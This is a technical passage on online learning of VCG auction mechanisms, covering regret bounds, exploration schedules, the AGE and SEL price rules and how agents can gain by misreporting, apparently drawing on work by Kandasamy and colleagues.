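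The halfway point is 3 + 3δ. If H ends up above it in the first problem, the total price error is at least 3δT. If H ends up below it in the second, the error is at least as large in the other direction. With n agents, the error is at least n(n − 1)δT/2. To avoid an error this large, the mechanism must end up on the correct side of the halfway point in both problems, so it has to determine which problem it is in.

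Outcome 0 can't help with that, since it produces the same rewards in both. Let x be the expected number of times the mechanism tries the other outcomes in the first problem. Each trial yields n − 1 rewards whose averages differ by δ between the problems. A standard inequality from hypothesis testing then gives

P(above the line in the first problem) + P(below the line in the second) ≥ (1/2) × exp(−(n − 1)δ²x / 2)

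With few trials the right-hand side is close to 1/2, so the mechanism will often be wrong in at least one of the two problems. The right-hand side becomes small only when x is well above 1/((n − 1)δ²), and in the first problem every trial loses 1/2 in welfare. Putting the two kinds of loss together gives

sum of the expected VCG regrets in the two problems ≥ (n/10) × [2x + (1/2) × T(n − 1)δ × exp(−(n − 1)δ²x / 2)]

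The first term in the bracket grows with x and the second shrinks. Whatever x is, the bracket is at least

4/((n − 1)δ²) × log(T(n − 1)²δ³ / 8)

It remains to choose δ. If δ is large, a few trials are enough to tell the problems apart. If it is tiny, the mechanism can ignore the difference at little cost. Kandasamy and colleagues set

δ = (16 / (T(n − 1)²))^(1/3)

which makes the logarithm equal to log 2. The worse of the two problems has at least half the total regret, and that half works out to at least 0.0218 × (n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3), which they round down to 1/50. The condition that T is at least 128n keeps δ small enough for outcome 0 to remain the best one in the second problem.

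With two agents and a million rounds, δ is about 0.025, and the agents owe the seller either nothing or about 50,000 in total. The only way to tell which is to run on the order of 1/δ², or 1,600, trials that lose about 1/2 each.

The published proof contains two errors, but the theorem still holds. The paper's display (11) has an extra factor of n in the price term, which the next steps drop. The proof also treats H as computable from the data alone, but H includes the true values of the outcomes tried. Those values are slightly higher in the second problem, so the line isn't in quite the same place in both problems. Making δ a third smaller fixes this, because the welfare lost in each trial then exceeds the discrepancy, and the constant of 1/50 still holds.

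### How much the bound rules out

The constant 1/50 is small, partly because the proof rounds down several times. For two agents and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees a VCG regret of at least 200, which is less than √T. This bound exceeds √T only after about 16 billion rounds. For ten agents and a million rounds, the guarantee is about 3,700. So the theorem is good evidence about how regret must grow, but it isn't a good way to predict a seller's loss in a particular market.

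This result also concerns the worst case, though a less contrived one than in ordinary bandit problems, where the gaps between the options have to shrink as T grows. Here the best outcome stays ahead of the others by nearly 1/2 however large T is, and only the uncertainty about the price shrinks. A clear best outcome therefore doesn't make the prices easier to learn. Trials that lose less welfare would help. In the two hard problems, every outcome that reveals anything about the prices loses about 1/2 in welfare, but a cloud provider may be able to try a service level on one customer while keeping the others at the levels that suit them best.

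The theorem bounds the expected value of the largest of the three regrets, not the largest of the three expected values. A mechanism whose prices were right on average could leave both the agents and the seller with a small expected regret, since it would overcharge in some runs and undercharge in others. But the participants go through only one run, and in that run somebody bears the loss. A later section explains how the pricing rule influences who that is.

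Regret can be much lower when it measures only welfare, as *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) shows. In its setting, a platform buys a service, such as reserve power, from producers who know their own costs. The platform has to learn from experience how valuable each producer's service is under different conditions. If producers bid truthfully, an upper-confidence rule keeps the welfare regret to about √T.

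Payments are again the obstacle. Chen and colleagues study mechanisms that learn payments from M rounds chosen without regard to the bids, then keep those payments fixed. They prove that a weighted sum of the welfare regret and the most a producer can gain by lying is, in the worst case, at least of order M + (T − M)/√M. This is the same trade-off as before, with the same minimum near T^(2/3). With M = √T, the welfare regret stays near √T, but the possible gain from lying grows like T^(3/4).

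They also simulated three producers under three conditions for a million rounds. A mechanism that stopped learning after its exploration phase lost 5,235 in welfare, while one that fixed only its payments and kept improving its choices lost 528. The simulation removed the noise from rewards after the exploration phase, which can only have helped the second mechanism, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

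The two lower bounds differ in how price errors cause harm. In the bound of Chen and colleagues, the errors give producers a reason to lie, and the bound applies only to mechanisms that stop updating payments. The bound of Kandasamy and colleagues applies to every mechanism and assumes that nobody lies. Its T^(2/3) rate comes entirely from having to try outcomes that the mechanism would otherwise avoid, in order to measure them. In auctions with unknown click rates, by contrast, requiring exact truthfulness can by itself raise regret to the same rate.

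## How the mechanism explores and chooses outcomes

VCG-Learn, an algorithm by Kandasamy and colleagues, keeps returning to exploration for as long as it runs, even after the best outcome is clear. It must do this because VCG prices depend on outcomes that a good bandit algorithm would soon stop trying.

### The schedule

VCG-Learn divides time into brackets, numbered q = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each bracket has two phases:

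1. **Exploration.** For K rounds, the mechanism rotates the allocations until every agent has had every one of them. It charges nothing and collects the agents' reports.
2. **Exploitation.** For the next (5/6) × K × √q rounds, rounded down, it picks the outcome that looks best so far and charges prices based on the same data.

If ten agents compete for one item, K is 10, because only one agent can have the item at a time. The first and 57th brackets then both have 10 exploration rounds, but the first has 8 exploitation rounds and the 57th has 62.

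The first Q brackets contain KQ exploration rounds. The number of exploitation rounds is about

(5/6) × K × (√1 + √2 + … + √Q) ≈ (5/6) × K × (2/3) × Q^(3/2) = (5/9) × K × Q^(3/2)

In a long run, nearly all of the T rounds are exploitation rounds, so T is roughly (5/9) × K × Q^(3/2). Solving for Q gives about 1.5 × (T/K)^(2/3) brackets, and therefore about 1.5 × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) exploration rounds.

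Exploration takes up a larger share of shorter runs, so both exploration and exploitation rounds have to be counted. With K = 10, the formulas give 570 exploration rounds and 2,391 exploitation rounds for 57 brackets. The exact total, with rounding, is 2,965 rounds, so about 19% of the rounds in a 3,000-round run are exploration.

| Rounds, with K = 10 | Brackets | Exploration rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
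| 3,000 | 57 | 570 | 19% |
| 100,000 | about 660 | about 6,600 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | about 3,120 | about 31,200 | 3.1% |

Suppose the ten agents' values for the item are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. An exploration round then produces an average welfare of 0.55 instead of 0.9, so 570 exploration rounds lose about 200 of the 2,700 in welfare that VCG would have produced over 3,000 rounds.

The square root in the schedule comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the exploitation phase of bracket q lasts about K × q^d rounds. If K is fixed, T rounds contain about T^(1/(d+1)) brackets, and the exploration loss is of the same order. Each allocation is tried once per bracket, so the estimates are off by about one over the square root of the number of brackets. Over T rounds these errors add up to about T^(1 − 1/(2(d+1))). With d = 1, the exploration loss is only about √T, but the errors add up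 to T^(3/4). With d = 0, the mechanism explores a fixed share of the time, so the loss grows in proportion to T. The two losses grow equally fast when d = 1/2, and both are then of order T^(2/3). The factor 5/6 affects only the constants.

The schedule never uses T, so the seller doesn't need to know in advance how long the mechanism will run. Ordinary explore-then-commit requires T in advance because it sets the number of trials at the start. Chen and colleagues, whose procurement mechanisms explore once at the beginning, mention the standard remedy of restarting the algorithm with a planned length that doubles each time, which adds a logarithmic factor to the regret.

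### Estimates and confidence bounds

For each agent and each allocation, the mechanism keeps the average of the rewards she has reported. It moves any average below 0 up to 0 and any above 1 down to 1, because the model assumes that all values lie in that range. The confidence bounds are then

average ± σ × √((5 log r + 2 log S) / N)

Here N is the number of reports in the average, S is the number of different allocations an agent can receive, and r is one more than the number of exploitation rounds so far. The constant σ measures how noisy the rewards are, and the mechanism requires its value as an input. For rewards that always lie between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is large enough. A business whose revenue depends on a few big orders would need a larger σ.

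These bounds are wide. With ten agents, one item and σ = 1/2, the margin after 57 brackets is still 0.42 on each side, which is more than six times the standard error. After a million rounds it is about 0.075. The reason for such caution is that the bounds have to hold for every allocation and in nearly every round of a run that may never end. For a given allocation and a fixed N, the chance that the true value lies above the upper bound is at most

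exp(−(5 log r + 2 log S) / 2) = 1 / (S × r^(5/2))

The same holds for the lower bound. Summing over both bounds and all S allocations gives a failure probability of at most 2/r^(5/2) per agent and round. This shrinks fast enough that its sum over all rounds is finite. Kandasamy and colleagues show that a truthful agent has, in expectation, at most 4 exploitation rounds in which any of its values falls outside its bounds. If N depends on earlier rewards, the proof has to cover every value N might have taken, which lowers the exponent from 5/2 to 3/2 and raises the limit from 4 to 6.

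### Choosing an outcome

In each exploitation round, the mechanism adds up the agents' upper bounds for each outcome, subtracts the seller's cost, and picks the outcome with the highest total. This total is an upper confidence bound on welfare.

For example, two cloud customers, Dora and Emma, can each get a basic or fast service level. The mechanism has mostly given Dora the fast level and Emma the basic one, so its estimates of how much they value those levels are accurate to within 0.05. Its estimates of the other two values are accurate only to within 0.20.

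| Dora, Emma | Estimated values | Seller's cost | Estimated welfare | Margins | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, basic | 0.4 + 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 + 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Fast, basic | 0.8 + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Basic, fast | 0.4 + 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 + 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fast, fast | 0.8 + 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.20 | 0.75 |

The usual outcome, fast for Dora and basic for Emma, has the highest estimated welfare. But the mechanism picks the reverse, because that outcome has so few reports that it could still be the best. If the new reports are no better than the old ones, the margins of uncertainty shrink and the mechanism soon goes back to the usual outcome.

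For an agent who participates by bids, the mechanism sets the average and both bounds equal to her bid, so she adds no margin to any outcome. If Emma had bid 0.5 for basic and 0.7 for fast, the four upper bounds would be 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55. The mechanism would pick basic for both, since the only thing it could still learn without losing much value is what basic is worth to Dora. A bidder still gets her share of free allocations in the exploration phases, but the mechanism doesn't collect her feedback on them, so it can't correct a mistaken bid. If every agent bids, the mechanism learns nothing from exploration, and the seller would do better to run the ordinary VCG mechanism from the start.

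### Using some of the data or all of it

The seller must decide which reports to include in the averages. Under the setting Kandasamy and colleagues call ETC (explore-then-commit), the averages include only reports from exploration rounds, and the mechanism doesn't collect reports in other rounds. Under OPT (optimistic), the averages include reports from all rounds.

Under ETC, the outcome with the highest upper bound is the one with the highest estimated welfare, so the upper bounds don't affect the choice. Each agent gets every allocation at least once in each bracket's exploration phase, and the mechanism uses only one report per allocation from that phase. An agent's margin is therefore the same for all her allocations, and adding it raises every outcome's total equally. In the example, ETC would pick fast for Dora and basic for Emma until the next exploration phase. The example's unequal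 margins can arise only under OPT.

ETC ignores most of the data the mechanism could learn from. In the auction with ten agents, the best agent gets the item in most of the roughly 970,000 exploitation rounds of a million-round run, but ETC estimates her value from only about 3,120 reports. In return, the seller gets better protection against lying, since no agent's report can affect which data the mechanism collects later.

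Kandasamy and colleagues prove the following bounds on the expected welfare regret when all agents are truthful and T is more than 2K. V_max is an upper limit on welfare in one round. The published formulas leave out σ in the terms for estimation error, but the proof requires it:

ETC: (3V_max + 10σn√log(ST)) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + 4nV_max

OPT: 9σn√(ST log(ST)) + 3V_max × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + 6nV_max

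Both contain the term 3V_max × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which bounds the loss from exploration, since there are at most 3K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) exploration rounds and each can lose at most V_max. The last term in each accounts for the few rounds in which a confidence bound fails.

The rest is the loss from choosing wrong outcomes in exploitation rounds, and here the two settings differ. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the loss in a round is at most twice the chosen outcome's margin, just as in an ordinary bandit problem, and that margin is the sum of the agents' margins. Under ETC, these margins depend only on the number of exploration phases, so they shrink like (K/t)^(1/3) in round t, and their sum over T rounds is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Under OPT, an allocation's margin shrinks every time the mechanism uses it. If an agent has had the allocation N times, its margins add up to a multiple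 of

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N

Over all S allocations, this is at most 2√(ST), so the loss from wrong choices is only of order √T.

How much OPT helps therefore depends on exploration's share of the total. With one item, V_max is 1 however many agents compete for it, and the OPT bound is much smaller than the other bound. With n cloud customers who can all be served well at once, V_max can be close to n. Exploration alone then contributes up to about n × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) to the total, and the two bounds grow at the same rate apart from a logarithm.

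Both bounds are far too high to use as forecasts. For ten agents, one item, σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, the ETC bound is about 4.2 million, although a mechanism that wasted every round would lose at most 1 million. The ETC bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 110 million rounds. The OPT bound is about 307,000, while there are only about 31,200 exploration rounds.

Simulations give a better idea of typical losses. In the procurement problem that Chen and colleagues simulated, the explore-then-commit (ETC) mechanism lost 712 in welfare over 50,000 rounds and 5,235 over a million. It explored for about 2,820 rounds in the first case and 20,800 in the second, so it lost about 0.25 per exploration round in both. This suggests that nearly all of the loss came from exploration rather than from wrong choices afterwards. When one option is so clearly the best, switching VCG-Learn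 from ETC to OPT would save little, since both explore on the same schedule. OPT should help more when the options are close and the rewards noisy. Kandasamy and colleagues simulated such a case, with ten agents whose values were about 0.08 apart, and OPT had clearly lower welfare regret than ETC.

### Why OPT still needs forced exploration

An optimistic algorithm doesn't usually need separate exploration rounds, because it tries uncertain options on its own. If welfare were all that mattered, OPT could drop these rounds and reduce its regret to about √T. Kandasamy and colleagues keep them because the prices depend on them, as does the proof that an agent gains little by lying when the others are truthful.

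In the auction with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the standard upper-confidence rule tries agent 2 about 1,230 times, and the price error over a million rounds is about 14,000. VCG-Learn's exploration phases give agent 2 the item about 7,000 times, which reduces the error to about 6,000. But each free trial loses 0.3 for agent 2 and 0.7 for agent 3, or 7,000 in total, so there is hardly any net benefit at a million rounds.

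The benefit appears in longer runs, because the number of times the upper-confidence rule tries agent 2 grows only with the logarithm of T. Over 100 million rounds, it would try her at most about 1,640 times, and its price error would add up to about 1.2 million. VCG-Learn would try her about 153,000 times, with a price error of about 128,000 and an exploration loss of about 153,000. The total, about 281,000, is less than a quarter of the upper-confidence rule's price error.

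Some sellers don't need accurate prices. Kandasamy and colleagues give the example of a team that runs a computing cluster for other teams in the same organisation and has no interest in its own revenue. This team could pick the outcome with the highest upper bound in every round, set prices that favour the agents, and keep both the welfare regret and the agents' regret near √T, provided the agents are truthful. But the agents would no longer have good reason to be truthful. Kandasamy and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that any mechanism that gives agents good reason to be truthful must have regret above √T, even when the seller doesn't care about revenue.

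### Allocations, outcomes and the seller's costs

The regret bounds contain K and S but not the number of joint outcomes, because the mechanism learns each agent's values from her own reports alone and adds them up to estimate the welfare of an outcome. It can therefore pick an outcome that it has never tried as a whole. If 20 customers can each receive any of 5 service levels, there are about 95 trillion possible outcomes, but the mechanism doesn't have to try them all, so an exploration phase takes only 5 rounds.

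K can be larger than the number of allocations if participants can't all receive the same allocation at once. If the cluster can give the fastest level to only 2 of the 20 customers at a time, exploration takes at least 10 rounds. With 4 advertising slots and 20 advertisers, it takes 20 rounds, because each slot has to go to each advertiser once.

The saving depends on the assumption that each agent cares only about her own allocation. If a customer's speed depends on who else is using the same machine, her allocation has to include her neighbours, and there can be as many allocations as outcomes. Trying every allocation is impossible if allocations are continuous quantities, such as how much electricity a household uses. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that each agent's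 cost is a weighted sum of d known features. However many allocations there are, the planner then needs only d(d+1)/2 different comparisons between them, each repeated often enough to reach the desired accuracy.

Adding up separate estimates makes learning easier, but the mechanism still has to find the best of those 95 trillion outcomes in every exploitation round. Kandasamy and colleagues assume that it can do this exactly. If it can only find an outcome with, say, at least 90% of the highest possible total, its welfare regret still grows more slowly than T when measured against 90% of the best welfare. The effect on the agents' and the seller's regret is harder to determine, and the effect on truthfulness is even less clear. The proof that VCG is truthful requires the mechanism to maximize reported welfare exactly. With an approximate search, an agent might gain by misreporting to steer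 the search towards a better outcome.

The seller's costs are harder to handle if they are also unknown. The mechanism can estimate them with separate confidence bounds, and Kandasamy and colleagues note that regret of order T^(2/3) is still possible. But the cost depends on the whole outcome, so the mechanism may have to try every outcome, not just every allocation. With ten customers and two service levels, K would rise from 2 to 1,024, and the number of exploration rounds, which grows like K^(1/3), would be about 8 times as large. With 20 customers and five levels, a single exploration phase would take 95 trillion rounds. The noise in the seller's total cost may also grow with the number of customers, which would widen the confidence bounds and raise everyone's regret.

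The seller could avoid this if the total cost were a sum of separate costs, one for each customer and service level, because the mechanism could learn those costs in the same few rounds as the customers' values. But then customers would save nothing by sharing machines, and those savings are the main reason to choose everyone's service level together.

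## How prices divide the cost of uncertainty between agents and seller

However well VCG-Learn explores, its estimates have margins of error when it charges agents, so its prices will be somewhat too high or too low. The agents' payments go to the seller, so one side's loss from a wrong price is the other's gain. Kandasamy and colleagues let the seller choose in advance which side the errors should favour.

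### The two price rules

The VCG price is the best welfare the others could have had without agent i, minus the welfare they get at the chosen outcome. VCG-Learn replaces both quantities with estimates:

pᵢ = Fᵢ − Gᵢ

Fᵢ estimates the value that the other agents and the seller could have had without agent i, and Gᵢ estimates the value they get from the outcome the mechanism picks. The agent-favouring rule, AGE, calculates Fᵢ from lower confidence bounds and Gᵢ from upper ones, which makes the price low. The seller-favouring rule, SEL, does the reverse. Both rules apply only to exploitation rounds, because agents pay nothing in exploration rounds, and neither rule affects which outcome the mechanism picks.

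In the auction with one item and true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, suppose the mechanism's estimates are 0.88, 0.62 and 0.25, each with a margin of 0.05, and it assigns a value of zero, with no margin, to an agent without the item. Agent 1 gets the item. Without her, agent 2 would get it, so F₁ is 0.57 under AGE and 0.67 under SEL. The other agents get nothing, so G₁ is zero and agent 1 pays F₁.

Agent 2 should pay nothing, because agent 1 gets the item with or without her. But F₂ and G₂ are now both estimates of agent 1's value, taken from opposite ends of the same confidence interval. Under AGE, agent 2's price is 0.83 − 0.93 = −0.10, so the seller pays her. Under SEL, it is 0.93 − 0.83 = 0.10, so she pays the seller even though she doesn't get the item. The same is true of agent 3.

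| | VCG with known values | AGE | SEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pays | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Agent 2 pays | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent 3 pays | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Seller receives | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

Most of the difference in revenue comes from the two agents who get nothing.

The effect is much larger when many agents receive something at once. Suppose a cluster can serve ten customers without conflict or cost, and the mechanism estimates each customer's value at 0.5, again with a margin of 0.05. Serving one customer takes nothing from the others, so every VCG price is zero. For each customer, the other nine have a total value between 4.05 and 4.95. AGE therefore charges each customer 4.05 − 4.95 = −0.90, and SEL charges each 0.90 for a service worth 0.5. In either case, payments total 9 per round, although the service is worth only 5 to all ten customers. With n customers and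 a margin of m, the total is 2n(n − 1)m, which grows like n².

Negative prices violate "no positive transfers", the property that the seller never pays the agents. Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of AGE. A seller could raise negative prices to zero, but the paper's proofs don't cover that change.

There are also intermediate rules. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022), which learns prices from a fixed set of past records instead of by exploring, lets the designer choose upper or lower bounds separately for Fᵢ and Gᵢ. If both use upper bounds, agent 1 in the example pays 0.67 and the losers pay 0.93 − 0.93 = 0. If both use lower bounds, she pays 0.57 and the losers again pay nothing. Prices can't be negative in either case, because Fᵢ is the maximum of the same estimates that Gᵢ uses. But a price can be too high or too low, so neither side has the protection that AGE or SEL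 would give it. *Pessimism meets VCG* concentrates on the two extremes and suggests that the seller should bear the cost of uncertainty when allocating public goods, while a profit-maximising company would rather pass it on to the agents.

### What each side can lose

Kandasamy and colleagues prove separate bounds for each combination of price rule and data setting. ETC uses only the reports from exploration rounds, while OPT uses reports from all rounds. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and E stands for K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), the order of the number of exploration rounds. S is the number of allocations an agent can receive, and V_max is the upper limit on welfare in one round. The regret columns assume that all agents are truthful, while the last column assumes only that the agent herself is.

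| Setting | Each agent's regret | Seller's regret | How far below zero a truthful agent's expected total utility can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETC, AGE | E | n² × E | E |
| ETC, SEL | n × E | V_max × E | n × E |
| OPT, AGE | √(ST) + dᵢ × E | n² × √(ST) + n² × E | √(ST) |
| OPT, SEL | n × √(ST) + n × E | V_max × E | n × √(ST) |

Here dᵢ is the most that agent i can lose in one free trial compared with VCG. It is zero for an agent who would get nothing under VCG, since a free trial can't leave her worse off.

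An agent's regret under AGE doesn't grow with n, because errors about the other agents can't hurt her. To see why, put the AGE price into her utility:

uᵢ = (upper bound on welfare at the chosen outcome) − (upper bound on her value − her true value) − Fᵢ

The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest upper bound on welfare, so the first term is at least V(ω⋆), the best true welfare. Fᵢ comes from lower bounds, so it is at most the best true welfare without agent i. As long as the confidence bounds hold, her utility is therefore at least her VCG utility minus twice her own margin. Over T rounds, her margins add up to order E under ETC but only to order √(ST) under OPT, as in the welfare regret bounds. An agent with dᵢ = 0 has a regret of order √T, even though the mechanism's VCG regret can't be that low.

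Under SEL, agent i pays for uncertainty about the other agents' values. Fᵢ and Gᵢ can each be wrong by the combined margins of those n − 1 agents, and both errors raise her price. OPT helps with Gᵢ, which concerns the outcome the mechanism keeps choosing. It helps little with Fᵢ, which may concern an outcome the mechanism chooses only during exploration, so n × E remains in her regret under OPT.

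Under SEL, the seller earns at least as much in exploitation rounds as he would under VCG whenever the confidence bounds hold, even if the mechanism has picked the wrong outcome. He loses only from the roughly E free trials, each of which costs him at most V_max. Under AGE, he undercharges each of the n agents by up to the combined margins of about n others, which gives the n² factor in his loss. OPT again reduces only the part of the loss that comes from the chosen outcome.

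The agents' and the seller's bounds add up to order n² × E, while the welfare regret is at most of order n × E. These results are consistent because much of what the agents lose under SEL goes to the seller, and his bound doesn't count that gain.

Leon and Etesami use the same pair of price rules in markets that change over time, but the rules protect the seller less there. Even with prices that favour him, his regret bound contains a term of order n² × T^(2/3), as the bidders' bound does. Their proof shows that this is because the seller also has to estimate how the market moves from one state to the next, and the price rule protects him only against errors in the reported rewards.

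### When truthful agents end up below zero

Regret compares an agent's utility with what VCG would have given her. Individual rationality compares it with zero, and here OPT does better, with a possible loss of order √T under either price rule. The reason is that the mechanism's choice of outcome limits what it can charge. The chosen outcome has the highest total upper bound, so that total is at least as high as the upper bound on the others' best welfare without agent i. It follows that

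AGE price ≤ her own upper bound

SEL price ≤ her own upper bound + 2 × (the others' margins at the chosen outcome)

Only margins at the chosen outcome appear here, and under OPT those are the ones that shrink fastest. The upper bound for an agent who submits bids is her bid. Under AGE she therefore never pays more than her bid, and if the bid is truthful, her utility is never negative. Kandasamy and colleagues conclude that an agent who knows her values should submit them at the start. SEL does not guarantee this protection, even to a bidder. In the one-item example, agents 2 and 3 each lose 0.10, the maximum under the formula.

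SEL is asymptotically individually rational, since an agent's possible loss per round tends to zero, but her total loss can be very large. Suppose ten agents with values evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.9 compete for one item over a million rounds under ETC, with σ = 1/2, and agent 1 wins every exploitation round. Each loser pays twice agent 1's margin in each of those rounds, for a total of about 205,000 per loser. Her free trials are worth at most about 2,600, so she would have done far better not to participate. By the end she is still paying about 0.15 per round without receiving the item. The winner also loses money, because SEL overcharges her by about 0.11 per round on average, which is more than the 0.08 she would have gained per round under VCG.

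With OPT, a loser's payments would total about 15,000, because the mechanism would have many more reports from agent 1. With AGE and ETC, the seller would instead pay the nine losers about 1.85 million in total and collect only about 0.7 million from agent 1. Individual rationality as defined here protects only the agents, so nothing rules out this loss to the seller. Narrower confidence bounds would shrink all these amounts, but the proofs rely on the wide ones.

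### The upper bound on VCG regret

As the largest of n × welfare regret, the agents' summed regret and the seller's regret, VCG regret can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. The agents' regret equals the welfare regret minus the seller's regret, which gives

VCG regret ≤ (n + 1) × welfare regret + 2 × |seller's regret|

The absolute value is necessary because a large gain for the seller is a large loss for the agents. The welfare regret is at most of order n × E, and the seller's regret is at most of order n² × E in either direction. Kandasamy and colleagues thus get the same rate for all four settings:

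expected VCG regret is at most of order n² × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The price rule determines who bears the cost, but it doesn't change this rate. Using OPT instead of ETC doesn't change the rate either, but it reduces the constants. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the coefficient of the main n² term is 50σ under ETC and 20σ under OPT.

The lower bound, of order (n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3), has the same power of T as the upper bound but a smaller power of n. The gap can widen further because K can also grow with n. In the two hard problems behind the lower bound, each of the n + 1 or more outcomes counts as a separate allocation, so K is at least n + 1. The upper bound for those problems therefore grows at least like n^(7/3), and the two bounds differ by a factor of at least about n. The constants make the gap much larger. For ten agents and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 3,700, while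 the ETC upper bound is about 460 million, which is more than 90 times the total welfare available.

It isn't clear which of the two bounds is looser, but the n² seems to arise because several agents can receive something at the same time. With one item, at most one agent's value enters Fᵢ and at most one enters Gᵢ, so each price is off by a few margins instead of about n. The total price error is then of order n × E. Since K = n, this is n^(4/3) × T^(2/3), which has the same power of n as the lower bound. This match doesn't show that the bounds are tight in n even for one-item auctions, because the hard problems used to prove the lower bound aren't one-item auctions.

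### The simulation

Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten truthful agents competing for one item in each of the four settings. The rewards were very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 (a variance of 0.5), as large as the whole range of average values, from 0.2 to 0.9. The results are averages over 50 runs.

OPT did better than ETC on every measure. The agents had lower regret under AGE and the seller had lower regret under SEL, as the theory predicts. The price rule made no difference to welfare regret, since it doesn't affect outcomes.

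The nine agents with lower values had negative regret in all four settings because they received free items during exploration. A run of 3,000 rounds includes 58 exploration phases, and each agent gets one free item per phase. The 58 items are worth about 48 to agent 2, 43 to agent 3 and 25 to agent 7. In Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues' plots, the lowest marks on the regret scales for these three agents are −50, −40 and −25, so the free items explain nearly all of their gain. VCG would earn the seller 0.82 in each of the 580 exploration rounds, so he loses about 477 in those rounds whichever price rule he uses. The scale on the plot of his regret goes up to 600.

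But these numbers don't fit the published price rules. With noise of this size and the published confidence bounds, each loser should have paid more than 2,500 in total under SEL, and received as much under AGE. The plotted regrets are inconsistent with payments of that size, so the simulated prices must have differed from the published ones, at least for the losers. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence for the direction in which each setting shifts regret, but poor evidence for how much a seller or an agent would lose.

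The experiment would be weak evidence anyway. It uses only one set of values and one item, so it never tests the case in which many agents receive something at once and the price errors grow like n². It always has ten agents, and about 19% of its rounds are exploration, a far larger share than in a long run. Every agent reports truthfully, so the experiment can't show whether either price rule would give agents a reason to lie.

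## What an agent can gain by reporting falsely

The simplest way to cheat a seller who bases prices on past reports is to report low values in the first rounds, as Huh and Kandasamy explain in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (2024). Buyers who do this may miss a few purchases, but the price will fall in later rounds. This doesn't work directly in VCG-Learn, because the mechanism calculates an agent's price from its estimates of the other agents' values. Her own reports can affect only which outcome it picks and, under OPT, what it learns about the others, but she can benefit from either effect.

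### Two lies that pay

Suppose ten agents compete for one item under ETC, which uses only the reports from exploration rounds. Agent 1 values the item at 0.62, agent 2 at 0.60, and the other eight at 0.20. After a million rounds, each estimate has a margin of about 0.075, but in this example each happens to equal the true value. As before, the mechanism assigns a value of zero, with no margin, to an agent without the item.

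Under AGE, the price rule that favours agents, agent 1 wins the item and pays 0.525, the lower bound on agent 2's value, which leaves her with 0.095. Agent 2 doesn't get the item, but the seller pays her 0.15, twice agent 1's margin. If agent 1 lowers her reports until her average is just below 0.60, agent 2 wins the item and agent 1 receives the 0.15 instead, which is 0.055 more per round than she gets by reporting truthfully.

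Under SEL, which favours the seller, agent 2 has a reason to lie. If she is honest, she pays 0.15 per round and does not get the item. If she inflates her reports until her average is above 0.62, she wins and pays the upper bound on agent 1's value, 0.695, for an item worth 0.60 to her. She then loses 0.095 per round, 0.055 less than if she were honest.

An agent gains from these lies only when the two values differ by less than the margin. If agent 1 valued the item at 0.9, she would gain 0.375 by winning under AGE and would not want to lose. The lies also depend on prices being set with confidence bounds. If prices were based on plain averages, agent 1 would gain 0.02 by winning and nothing by losing, and agent 2 would end up 0.02 worse off by winning. But the seller would then give up the protection that AGE or SEL provides.

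An agent can easily shift an average. VCG-Learn keeps each average between 0 and 1 but doesn't limit individual reports, so after 3,120 honest reports a single report of 100 would raise agent 2's average by about 0.03. A seller would presumably reject such a report, but agent 2 could raise the average just as much by exaggerating slightly in every report.

Agents can also gain by using false reports to correct the mechanism's estimates of their values. Under ETC, an agent who wins most exploitation rounds experiences hundreds of thousands of rewards that she never reports, so her estimate of her value soon becomes much more accurate than the mechanism's. If the mechanism has overestimated her value and keeps charging her more for the item than it is worth to her, she can lower her next reports. She could also report her long-run average instead of her latest reward, which counts as a false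 report but would usually improve the mechanism's estimate.

### The theorem on VCG-Learn

Kandasamy and colleagues prove a limit on what any false strategy can gain, however complicated it is. Under ETC, for an agent who reports rewards and for T above 2K, with S the number of allocations she can receive,

expected total gain ≤ 10σ√log(ST) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + 4

The theorem holds however the other agents behave, so the mechanism is asymptotically truthful. An agent who submits bids can't gain anything by reporting falsely. Both results hold under either price rule.

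The guarantee is weaker under OPT, which uses reports from all rounds. The main term of the bound is 6n + 2 times as large, and the 4 becomes 12n. The theorem also requires the other agents to report from fixed distributions, so an agent's report may depend on chance and on the allocation she has just received, but not on anything earlier. Honest agents meet this condition, as do agents who always report half their rewards or who submit false bids, but an agent who is honest for 500 rounds and then starts to lie does not. Because the condition holds when all the others are honest, OPT is asymptotically Nash incentive-compatible. Kandasamy and colleagues offer it mainly for sellers who don't expect agents to be very strategic and would rather not waste data.

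### Current lies and past lies

The proof compares a liar's utility in round t with what she would have had if she had always been honest. To do this, Kandasamy and colleagues imagine that just before round t she replaces every false report with the reward she really experienced. Her gain in that round is then the sum of two parts:

gain from the current lie = (utility if she lies) − (utility if she corrects her reports)

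gain from past lies = (utility if she corrects her reports) − (utility if she was always honest)

Under explore-then-commit (ETC), an agent gains nothing from past lies. The exploration rounds are fixed in advance, and the mechanism uses only the reports from those rounds. Once she corrects her reports, the mechanism has the same data as if she had been honest from the start, so it picks the same outcome and charges the same price.

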